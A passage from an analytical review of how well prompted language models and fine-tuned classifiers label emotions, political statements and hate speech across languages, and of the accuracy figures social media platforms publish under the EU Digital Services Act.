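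The Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa results come close to a controlled comparison, because the texts in Emakhuwa, a language of northern Mozambique, are translations of the Portuguese ones. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.4 in Portuguese and 20.4 in Emakhuwa, and three of the other four models also lost close to half their score. The fifth, Dolly, scored only 16.7 even in Portuguese. Translation may have made some of the emotions less clear, but a loss of this size on the same headlines is strong evidence that these models could hardly read Emakhuwa.

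Muhammad and colleagues also compared instructions in English with instructions in the language of the texts. English usually worked better, most clearly for low-resource languages such as Hausa and Emakhuwa. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which did better on Algerian Arabic with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic. This agrees with the controlled results for Burmese and Korean.

In *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills*, Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025) tested LLMs on 1,000 posts about the war in Ukraine, nearly all in Russian. They recommend Russian instructions for Russian posts, but their best result, an F1 of 0.84 from GPT-4, came from English instructions. A small Llama model given Russian instructions and no examples scored 0.26. Their advice may suit some of the models they tested, such as GPT-3.5, but it is not a general rule.

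Small score differences between languages are unreliable, partly because scores also vary with the wording of the question. On the English emotion texts, three wordings of the same question gave Llama 3.3 scores from 62.1 to 66.3 and Dolly scores from 36.5 to 44.5. The test data can also have faults. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that the German test file contains every text twice. The duplicates don't change the score, but they double the apparent sample size, which would make a standard margin of error about 30% too narrow.

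The gaps are much smaller for better-resourced languages. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, tested prompted models on parliamentary speeches in English, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, using test sets built in the same way for each language. Instructions and label descriptions were in English. Macro F1 was lower in the South Slavic languages than in English, by 2 to 7 points for sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and 3 to 10 points for policy topic (22 categories). GPT-5 scored 2 points lower on sentiment and 5 lower on topic. Llama 3.3, which officially supports eight languages but none of the South Slavic ones, scored 5 and 7 points lower.

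Even those gaps may overstate the effect of language. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the topic test sets built for ParlaCAP, a collection of eight million speeches from 28 European parliaments. GPT-4o's macro F1 on these sets was 0.74 in English, 0.72 in Serbian, 0.68 in Croatian and 0.63 in Bosnian. Speakers of the last three understand one another easily, so the difference between Serbian and Bosnian can hardly be due to language. Debates in the Bosnian parliament are less structured, and the person who labelled them found more speeches that were vague or borderline.

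### Prompted against fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuned classifiers usually outperform LLM classifiers when enough labelled text is available, but the margin varies widely. The table shows macro F1 on tasks where both were tested on the same texts.

| Task | Best prompted model tested | Best fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist incidents, English | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Election statements, many languages | 0.30 | 0.47 |
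| Emotions, English | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Emotions, Kinyarwanda | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Parliamentary topics, Serbian | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Parliamentary topics, Bosnian | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The figures for election statements come from a subset of 51,716 on which Li and Fang ran the four cheaper models and ManifestoBERTa, a classifier trained on earlier manifestos. They first removed every manifesto and every exact sentence that could have been in ManifestoBERTa's fine-tuning data. ManifestoBERTa's exact accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 33.7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 48.4% on the other sample of 30,000, so the strongest prompted models may be close to ManifestoBERTa. Nobody has yet compared them on the same statements.

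The best fine-tuned classifier beat the best prompted model at classifying emotions in 16 of 23 languages. This count excludes Romanian because its scores are identical in two tables that should describe different experiments. The training sets in those 16 languages had only 1,000 to about 3,700 texts. The prompted models did clearly better in Afrikaans, Algerian Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese.

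How prompted models compare with fine-tuned classifiers seems to depend a lot on the kind of label. In the South Slavic study, most prompted models equalled or beat the fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, a concept that needs little explanation. Fine-tuned classifiers beat most prompted models on topics and web genres, where the categories follow written guidelines. Across all the tests, GPT-5 had the best mean rank, 2.3 out of ten, followed by GPT-4o at 2.4 and the fine-tuned classifiers at 3.2. In English alone, the fine-tuned classifiers had a worse mean rank of 4.7.

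Putting the guidelines into the prompt evidently does not always help. Li and Fang attached the whole coding handbook in a pilot and saw no improvement. The pilot was small and they did not report it in detail, so fuller definitions are still worth testing on any new task.

The two approaches can also be combined. For ParlaCAP, GPT-4o labelled about 35,000 speeches from 29 parliaments for roughly $100, and Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on those labels. The small model's macro F1 was within 0.02 of GPT-4o's in all four test languages. It takes about 0.02 seconds per speech, while most prompted models in the South Slavic study took between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds. This is a 30- to 70-fold difference, though it is given in the study's text as three to seven times slower.

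The small model had trouble with one rare topic, "Public Lands", because only 145 of the labelled speeches were about it. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues searched the parliamentary records for phrases such as "national park" and "forest fire", had GPT-4o label what they found, and added 779 examples. F1 on the topic rose from 0.30 to 0.80. Giving existing examples more weight seems to achieve less. Meher made each hijacking count 136 times as much as each bombing during training, but Confli-mBERT still found only 40 of the 154 hijackings in the full test data.

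The ParlaCAP scores for rare topics are probably too high, because GPT-4o also helped to choose the test speeches. It labelled 10,000 speeches from each parliament, the researchers sampled 40 from each topic it had assigned, and a human expert labelled those afresh. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 speeches are about public lands. GPT-4o recognises 50 of them but labels the other 50 as government operations, a label it gives to 2,000 speeches in total. The test set will contain 40 of the recognised speeches and, on average, one of the missed ones, so GPT-4o's measured recall will be about 98% when its true recall is 50%. The small model learned from GPT-4o's labels and probably misses many of the same speeches, so its recall may be inflated too. GPT-4o's precision is not inflated in this way, because the 40 speeches are a fair sample of those it gave the label.

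Fine-tuned classifiers also have the advantage that they cannot invent labels. In the South Slavic study, a small DeepSeek model gave 8% of news articles a label that did not exist, while the other models did so for less than 1%. Newer models almost never do this on simple tasks. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* sent each system 50,532 requests with four possible emotions and counted nine failures for GPT-6 Luna.

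### When the human coders disagree

Low scores may reflect disagreement among the coders more than errors by the models. If two experts often give the same sentence different codes, no classifier can agree with both.

The objection is a serious one for the manifestos. In 2012, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit asked trained coders to label two excerpts that already had an official coding. Li and Fang recalculated the results and found that the coders matched the official code for 47% of the statements in a British excerpt and 60% in one from New Zealand. This suggests that an exact accuracy of 48% could be about as good as a human coder's, although the excerpts were short and their mix of codes was very different from the benchmark's.

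ManifestoBench also contains 590 groups of identical sentences from the same manifesto, and in 161 of them (27%) the copies have different codes. Li and Fang removed the conflicting groups, saw accuracy change by less than 0.1 points and correctly concluded that duplicates did not cause the low scores. But the repeated sentences make up only about 1% of the data, so removing them could hardly change overall accuracy, and the test does not show whether the remaining sentences are coded consistently. Given how many of the groups conflict, sentences that appear only once may be coded with similar inconsistency. Some of the conflicts may be legitimate, since a coder sees the surrounding text and the same words can serve a different point in another paragraph. The models saw only the sentence, so they had no way to get both copies right.

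Other collections show similar limits. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the same scale as kappa and works for any number of coders. Three people who labelled about 400 Croatian speeches for ParlaCAP had an alpha of 0.59 to 0.68 with one another and 0.60 to 0.64 with GPT-4o. This suggests that, over all topics together, GPT-4o agreed with the human coders about as well as they agreed with each other. The 22 topics averaged only about 18 speeches each, too few to tell whether this holds for any single topic. For the South Slavic sentiment data, agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.66, below the usual threshold of 0.667.

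In the Ukraine data, two native speakers disagreed about whether 184 of the 1,000 posts referred to a human rights violation, and a third person decided those cases. GPT-4's best accuracy was 82%, so it differed from the final label on nearly as many posts, about 180. Nemkova and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama both had lower precision on the disputed posts. Some of that drop could reflect a lower share of violations among those posts, but it is also consistent with models and people having trouble with the same indirect or ambiguous wording.

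Human disagreement cannot explain all of the models' errors, however. ManifestoBERTa was trained on the same kind of coding and given the same isolated sentences, and it got 52% of the codes right, so at least that much of the coding follows a pattern that a classifier can learn. GPT-5.4-nano, which was prompted, scored 18 points lower, and that gap is due to the model rather than to disagreement among the coders. The same argument applies to "Unknown" in the terrorism data. ConfliBERT reached an F1 of 0.65 on that label, while the commercial models scored 0.03 to 0.09. ConfliBERT could not have scored that high if the coders had used the label at random.

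Inconsistent coding lowers scores most on rare labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are threats, and a coder misses 20 of them and marks 50 harmless posts as threats. The coder is right about 99.3% of the posts. A perfect classifier would find only 80 of the 130 posts the coder labeled as threats, and 20 of the 100 threats it flagged would count as false alarms, so its F1 would be 0.70. If half the posts were threats and the coder made both kinds of error at the same rates, a perfect classifier would score 0.89. An F1 of 0.65 on a rare label might therefore be close to the best possible score or far below it, and readers can tell which only from the coders' agreement on that label.

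The quality of the reference labels may also differ between languages. In BRIGHTER, 5 to 30 people judged each English text, but only three judged each text in Igbo, Yoruba, Swahili and most of the other African languages. An emotion counted as present if at least two people chose it and its average intensity was above a set minimum. With three judges, one person changing their answer can easily reverse the label, so part of the gap between English and Yoruba may come from the labels. Muhammad and colleagues published every judge's answers, which would let someone measure that part.

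## Tests on random samples of real posts

The manifestos, parliamentary speeches and emotion texts were real, but researchers chose which ones to test, often to get enough examples of rare labels. A platform has to classify whatever its users post. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about three in every thousand tweets were hateful on one day in September 2022, averaged over eight languages. At that rate, a team that wants 1,000 hateful tweets for a test has to read about 345,000 random ones. Most teams therefore search where they expect to find hate instead of sampling at random.

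### How test sets come to hold so many positives

Researchers usually take a shortcut and collect only posts that contain words from a list of slurs and insults. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, point out that such a dataset contains no hate phrased in other words, so it can't be used to measure how much of that hate a classifier misses. They also describe a widely used dataset by Waseem and Hovy in which 31% of tweets are hateful. One user wrote 96% of its racist tweets and another wrote 44% of its sexist ones, so a classifier could do well on it by learning those two users' writing styles.

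Rahman and colleagues selected tweets with classifiers instead of word lists. They trained five kinds of model on five older datasets, ran them on a large random collection of tweets, and kept every tweet that any model scored above a threshold. People then labelled a random sample of the kept tweets and judged 14.1% of them hateful. Existing detectors did much worse on this new set. The selection method probably caused part of that drop, because it used the same kinds of model, so the set included tweets that those models had wrongly flagged as hateful.

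Other researchers deliberately balance the two classes. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen, 2018) uses 49,311 tweets from 367 accounts identified by hand as jihadist. For contrast, it uses tweets by reporters, imams and others, plus 15,000 random tweets to even out the sizes. The system was over 80% accurate. If it was right about 80% of each class, then in a feed where one tweet in 1,000 is jihadist, about one in 250 of the tweets it flagged would be jihadist. Its false positive rate on ordinary tweets about cooking or sports may have been far below 20%, but that rate can't be determined from accuracy on a balanced set.

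Balanced sets are reasonable for training, since a classifier needs many examples of a rare label to learn it. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses language models to generate hate speech, and its training set has 33,726 hateful texts and as many harmless ones, although its introduction notes that hate is relatively rare on real platforms. Precision measured on a held-out part of such a set is therefore a misleading estimate of precision on real posts.

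| Dataset | How the researchers got the texts | Share that is hateful |
|---|---|---|
| *PersonaHate* | Generated, then balanced | 50% |
| De Smedt and colleagues | Hand-picked accounts, then balanced | about 50% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Keywords | 31% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Pool of high-scoring tweets | 14.1% |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Random sample | 0.29% |

Definitions of hate also differ between these sets. Rahman and colleagues give a jibe at Republicans as one example of hate without hate words, but it would not count under Twitter's policy because a political party is not a protected group.

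### One day of Twitter

HateDay, a dataset that Manuel Tonneau and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025, contains 240,000 random tweets from September 21, 2022. It includes 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 from each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

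The team ran publicly available classifiers on HateDay and on two older kinds of test, academic datasets and *functional tests*. Functional tests are short sentences that researchers write to check one ability at a time.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Functional tests | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| HateDay | 9.4% |

A random ranking would score about 0.7%, the prevalence of hateful tweets, so 9.4% is about 13 times better than chance. The ranking is still a poor basis for automatic removal, because a platform that deleted every tweet ranked at or above a typical hateful one would delete roughly ten non-hateful tweets for each hateful one.

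The fall from 87.2% to 9.4% exaggerates how much worse the classifiers became. If two-thirds of the sentences in a functional test are hateful, a random ranking scores 67%. The rarity of hateful posts could therefore explain a large part of the drop on its own. It probably can't explain all of it, since the classifier that Baygin and colleagues simulated scored 35% at a similar prevalence. That comparison is rough because the classifiers are different.

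### Scores in each language

The best classifier for each language did better than the overall mean. These classifiers averaged 23.1% in the five European languages but 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

In the 2026 study, largely the same team extended the samples to 30,000 random tweets per language and applied Twitter's own policy, which leaves out the attacks on political groups that HateDay had counted. That exclusion is the main reason prevalence fell to 0.29%, and it means the scores below are not directly comparable with HateDay's. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, performed best among classifiers with a continuous score in all eight languages. The last column divides Perspective API's average precision by the prevalence.

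| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision | Multiple of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | 51 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | 87 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 32 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 49 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | 57 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | 197 |

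Arabic and Indonesian have the same average precision, but hate is half as common in the Indonesian sample, so the Indonesian ranking is arguably better. The multiple, however, favours rarer labels because it can go much higher for them. Turkish does badly on both measures, with the lowest average precision despite the second-highest prevalence. Its labellers agreed with one another more than those in any other language (a kappa of 0.65), so inconsistent reference labels are unlikely to explain the result.

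English does not have the highest score, despite having the most training data. Scores within English also vary by country. The best classifier scored 0.28 on tweets from India, 0.10 on those from Kenya, 0.07 on those from the United States and 0.05 on those from Nigeria. Hate was about three times as common in the Indian sample as in the Nigerian and American ones, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a single score for English would be a poor guide to the classifier's performance in Nigeria.

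### Why harmless tweets rank so high

The most common mistake is to confuse hate with rudeness. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Some of this may be unavoidable. Where only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, at least two-fifths of the top 0.5% would not be hateful even if the ranking were perfect. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate to criticise or report it, or depended on context or unusual spelling. Ordinary feeds contain much more swearing than hate, so a weakness that has little effect on an academic dataset can produce an overwhelming number of false alarms on real posts.

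HateDay also found that the groups academic datasets focus on are often not the ones people attack most in a given language or country. The violent tweets in the 2026 study include one against Tutsis and one that threatens a Greek if Greece and Turkey go to war. A classifier trained mainly on American insults would have seen few examples of either.

People disagree about many of these tweets too. Of 423 tweets labelled hateful, all three labellers had called 103 hateful, while only one labeller had called another 169 hateful. Those 169 must have received their final label after a discussion or a review by the study's first author, who checked every tweet with at least one vote for hate. A classifier that agreed with the other two labellers would miss all 169, which would lower its recall.

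### Whether newer models have closed the gap

HateDay's comparison included only two prompted classifiers, both 2024 models with 8 billion parameters, which was small even then. The 2026 study added GPT-5.1, with a definition of hate speech in the prompt but no worked examples. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but only with very low precision, so the gap between curated tests and real posts remained for a leading model of late 2025. It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed, because the study plots GPT-5.1's results without giving the figures and defines hate differently from HateDay. No result for a later model on these tweets seems to be available.

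When hate is this rare, even a good classifier can have low precision. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a classifier that finds 90% of hateful tweets must have a false positive rate of at most about 0.26% for half of its flagged tweets to be hateful. The prompt may also have increased false positives. It described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", while the labellers' rules required a direct attack or a call for violence. A stricter prompt might have raised precision, but Tonneau and colleagues report only one prompt. GPT-5.1 answered only 0 or 1, so there was no cut-off to adjust.

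### How much people would have to read

A classifier that is too imprecise to delete tweets can still rank them for human reviewers. The 3.2% of tweets that Perspective API scored highest contained about half of all hateful tweets. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, reviewers would read the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets and find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in every 22.

Moderators must read disproportionately more tweets to find more of the relevant ones. Tonneau and colleagues estimated how many moderators Twitter would need if each read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. Their main estimate assumes that three people read each tweet independently.

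| Goal, in all eight languages | Moderators, three readers per tweet | Moderators, one reader per tweet | Yearly cost with three readers, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 8,885 | 16.6% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 21,665 | 7,222 | 7.9% |

In the first row, moderators would read 7.1 million different tweets a day, about 7% of everything people posted in those languages. They would read about 39 tweets for each hateful one they found. The staff Twitter reported having in 2023 would have covered far less, from about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish to 25% in German.

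The second goal costs less because a few hateful tweets get most of the engagement. The top 11% received 80% of the likes, replies and shares, and two-thirds received none in the ten minutes before collection. The study treats these tweets as causing essentially no exposure, which seems too generous, since people can read a tweet without reacting to it. In German, however, the second goal costs more. Preventing 80% of engagement would cost $20.7 million a year, compared with $13.6 million for reviewing 80% of hateful tweets.

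These estimates assume that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, and don't count the harmless tweets that moderators would remove by mistake. If the three readers' joint verdict were wrong about 1% of the harmless tweets in the queue, moderators would remove about 69,000 harmless tweets a day, alongside at most 180,000 hateful ones.

### Sampling rare posts without losing the real proportions

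*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest gets a representative test every day more cheaply than by labelling a purely random sample. The company picks widely viewed and risky-looking posts more often than others, records each post's chance of selection, and gives more weight in the final estimate to posts with a lower chance.

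In a simplified, invented example, a model rates 10,000 of a million posts as risky and the rest as low-risk. A team labels 1,000 risky posts and 2,000 low-risk ones, so each risky post in the sample represents 10 posts and each low-risk post represents 495. If 200 of the risky posts and one of the low-risk posts break the rules, the estimate is 200 × 10 + 1 × 495 = 2,495 violations, or 0.25% of all posts. A plain random sample of 3,000 posts would contain only seven or eight violations. But a fifth of the estimate depends on one low-risk post. In a language where the model works poorly, more of the violations would be in the low-risk group, and the estimate for that language would be much noisier.

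Pinterest's labels come from a prompted classifier, whose own false alarms can distort the result. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with error rates from a sample that people have also labelled:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

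Without the correction, differences in prevalence between languages look smaller than they are. If the true prevalence were 0.5% in one language and 0.05% in another, the same classifier would measure 0.55% and 0.145%, reducing a tenfold difference to less than fourfold. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot use its samples to check HateDay's.

### What one day on one platform cannot show

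The data come from a single day, Wednesday, September 21, 2022, before Twitter changed owners and rules, and the amount and targets of hate change with the news. The data also lack posts that Twitter removed within about ten minutes. Labellers and classifiers saw only the text, without images or the surrounding conversation. The classifiers were public, and platforms' internal systems, which can use an account's history, may do better.

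The choice of languages is a larger limitation. The team considered only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset, so the results exclude the languages with the fewest resources for detecting hate, as well as Japanese, which made up 20.9% of tweets. Classifiers could perform better or worse in Swahili, Amharic and Hausa than in Turkish.

Even 30,000 tweets per language are too few to measure recall precisely on the rarest labels. With 32 hateful tweets in the Portuguese sample, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The English sample contained one violent hateful tweet, so measured recall on that label could only be 0% or 100%.

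## What the records of deployed systems show

Outsiders cannot run platforms' internal systems the way Tonneau and colleagues ran public classifiers, so they have to rely on what the companies publish. EU law now sets out much of what companies must disclose.

### What EU law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how they use automation in moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. For platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, Article 42(2)(c) requires these indicators for each official language of the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added standard templates in which platforms report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and describe how they calculated these figures. The first reports in this format covered the second half of 2025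 and came out in February 2026.

The wording about recall is odd because recall depends on the violations a system did not remove. A platform can calculate it only by estimating how many violations are still online, for example from a random sample of posts.

Accuracy is also undefined. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that a platform may calculate it by having experts re-review a sample of decisions, or as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. A platform that uses the second method can improve its score by granting fewer appeals. All three authors work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

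### High accuracy with low recall

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first harmonised reports from eight social media platforms. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are the platforms' own. The last column is calculated from them, assuming each platform measured all three on the same population.

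| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied prevalence of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | below about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | below about 2% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
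| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

The calculation adds up the two kinds of error. For every violation, a system misses (1 − recall) and wrongly removes recall × (1 − precision) / precision harmless items. Multiplying the sum by the prevalence gives the overall error rate, so

prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

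For Facebook, the bracket is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50. If Facebook rounded its accuracy to two decimals to get 1.00, the true accuracy was at least 0.995, so the error rate was at most 0.5%. Dividing 0.005 by 0.50 gives a prevalence of at most about 1%. At that prevalence, Facebook's automation can miss nearly half of all violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 1.00, because accuracy weights recall by prevalence.

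YouTube's figures for user content are more extreme. At the implied prevalence, a system that removed nothing would also have an accuracy of 98.9%. Out of a million items, about 10,800 would be violations, and the automation would catch 16. It seems unlikely that YouTube's automation misses almost everything, since the company also reported about 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative in six months. YouTube may count a violation as missed if a machine flagged it but a person made the decision. Trujillo and colleagues say only that the contrast with the recall for ads raises questions about how to interpret the figures.

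The implied prevalences also suggest that the platforms tested their systems on very different populations. Violations can't make up 96% of all TikTok videos, so TikTok probably tested its system on videos it had already flagged or removed. Recall on such a set doesn't count violations that were never flagged. TikTok's recall of 0.938 is therefore not evidence that it catches a larger share of violations than Facebook, whose recall is 0.52.

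Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84. These figures cannot all describe the same population, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.90, whatever the prevalence. The figures could be averages over countries, or they could come from different samples.

The reports also conflict with the EU's Transparency Database, where platforms record each moderation decision. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database has only 0.17 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell from the data which source was more accurate.

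These figures also measure more than language models. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automation: limits on how fast an account can post, software that matches copies of known violations, and artificial intelligence that assesses new text, images, audio and video. Matching copies is much easier than recognising a new threat, so a score that pools the two could be high even if the classifier is poor.

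### Two denominators for wrongful removals

Worldwide, less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter "was removed incorrectly", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This is a share of everything people posted, including posts that no system would have removed. At 200 billion posts, a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals.

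The share of removals that were correct is more informative. Social Media Today quotes Meta as putting it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The outlet also notes that removing much less content leads to fewer mistakes. Removing less may also lower recall.

A change in how people label posts can also look like a change in the posts themselves. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. The company plans to use AI in these measurements too. If the model used for measurement misses the same violations as the model used for moderation, measured recall will be too high.

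### Figures by language

Only four of the eight platforms reported their scores by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. The paper contradicts itself on LinkedIn, which it elsewhere describes as reporting by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts. Country is a poor substitute for language because a figure for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch, French and German.

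Even a complete report would leave large gaps. The law does not require figures for languages such as Arabic that have no official status in the EU, however many residents speak them. It requires a breakdown by language but not by type of violation within each language, so a platform can comply without publishing an error rate for threats in Polish.

Meta's report for the first half of 2025, the last before the new templates, uses a different measure, the *automation overturn rate*, and breaks it down by language. This rate is the share of automated removals that Facebook later reversed. The table shows 12 of the 24 languages.

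| Language | Automation overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Dutch | 20.3% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Lithuanian | 8.0% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

Reversal rates were not consistently lower in better-resourced languages. Facebook reversed more than three times as large a share of removals in Spanish as in Irish, although Spanish is in the best-resourced class on Joshi and colleagues' scale and Irish is in class 2.

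The overturn rate also depends on how often people appeal and how often their appeals succeed, so it is not enough to conclude that the automation works better in Irish. Suppose 20% of automated removals are wrong in each of two languages. If Facebook restores 80% of the wrongly removed posts in one and 30% in the other, the overturn rates are 16% and 6%, about the same as the rates for French and Romanian.

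Meta also gives an overall rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. This is lower than the rate in any of the 24 languages, so it cannot be an average of them. It probably includes account removals. Facebook's automation made 105 million of these in the EU in those six months, compared with 19 million removals of ordinary posts and comments. The overall rate therefore understates how often Facebook reversed automated removals of posts in every official EU language.

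### Reversals by type of violation

The same report breaks down removals and complaints by policy, but not by language. The counts include removals by both people and machines. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concern posts that Facebook removed in an earlier period.

| Policy | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Complaints, as a share of removals | Posts restored, as a share of complaints | Posts restored, as a share of removals |
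|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 91% | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 54% | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |

Cybersecurity and hateful conduct had the same share of removals restored, 2.5%. Hateful conduct removals drew many complaints, few of which succeeded. Few people complained about cybersecurity removals, but nearly all who did got their posts back, so the error rate for those 1.6 million removals could be far above 2.5%. It is very unlikely to be as high as 94%, the approximate rate if the complaints were typical of all cybersecurity removals, because people with a good case are more likely to complain.

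### What successful appeals prove

Agarwal and colleagues argue that records like these are unsuitable for estimating the number of mistakes but can set a minimum. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself has admitted was wrong. The number of wrongful removals must therefore be at least the number of successful appeals, however unrepresentative the people who appealed. If a share ε of the reversals did not correct real mistakes, then

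wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

In one example, a platform aims to keep wrongful removals to 3% or less. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%, on appeal. The platform has therefore missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were unjustified. It can conclude this before all the appeals have arrived, because later appeals can only raise the minimum number of wrongful removals.

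The argument requires every reversal to belong to one of the million removals, with no removal counted twice. The second reviewer must have had the same evidence and applied the same rules, so a post restored as a goodwill gesture or because its author supplied new context does not count. The complaints in the policy table do not meet the first condition because some concern earlier removals. The overturn rates by language meet it better because they cover removals made during the six-month period and include reversals up to a month after it ended.

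Facebook reversed 24.7% of its automated removals in Maltese. If every reversal corrected a mistake, precision was at most 75.3%. If a fifth of the reversals had other reasons, the limit rises to about 80%. In 13 of the 24 languages, including English, Facebook reversed more than 10% of automated removals. Meta's reported precision of above 90% for Facebook worldwide can be consistent with these figures because it covers all removals and more languages, but it is a poor estimate of precision for automated removals in Maltese or Italian.

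A low reversal rate does not prove that a system works well. Slovenian's 5.9% means that precision was at most about 94%, but it could have been 60% if most people never appealed. They may not know they can, or may not think it's worth the trouble. Agarwal and colleagues note that appeals give less protection to people who use them less. A platform can also lower the rate by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

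Rejected appeals can also hide errors, because the second reviewer works under the same policies and training as the first. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to an independent body. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the more than 1,800 disputes they reviewed and closed in the first half of 2025. People with strong cases are probably more likely to go that far, so 52% is not an estimate for all rejected appeals. In the first two years of the law, users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

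User reports set a similar minimum on missed violations. If a platform leaves a post up and then removes it after a report, under the same rules and with the same evidence, it has admitted a miss. Recall can therefore be at most

correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

This limit can be very loose. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 190,252 posts in the EU after people challenged its decision to leave them up. Given 23.8 million removals, recall was at most about 99.2%. For the next six months, Facebook reported 52% recall for its automation. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of removal, but the gap shows that many violations can stay online without appearing in complaint records.

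The EU rules require platforms to publish results but not to set a target in advance, so even a useful minimum may have no target to test. And if a platform defines accuracy by its reversals, as Meta did with the overturn rate, reversals can't serve as an independent check on that accuracy. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that in 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook wanted it to publish reversal rates but warned against using them as its only measure of accuracy.

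### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

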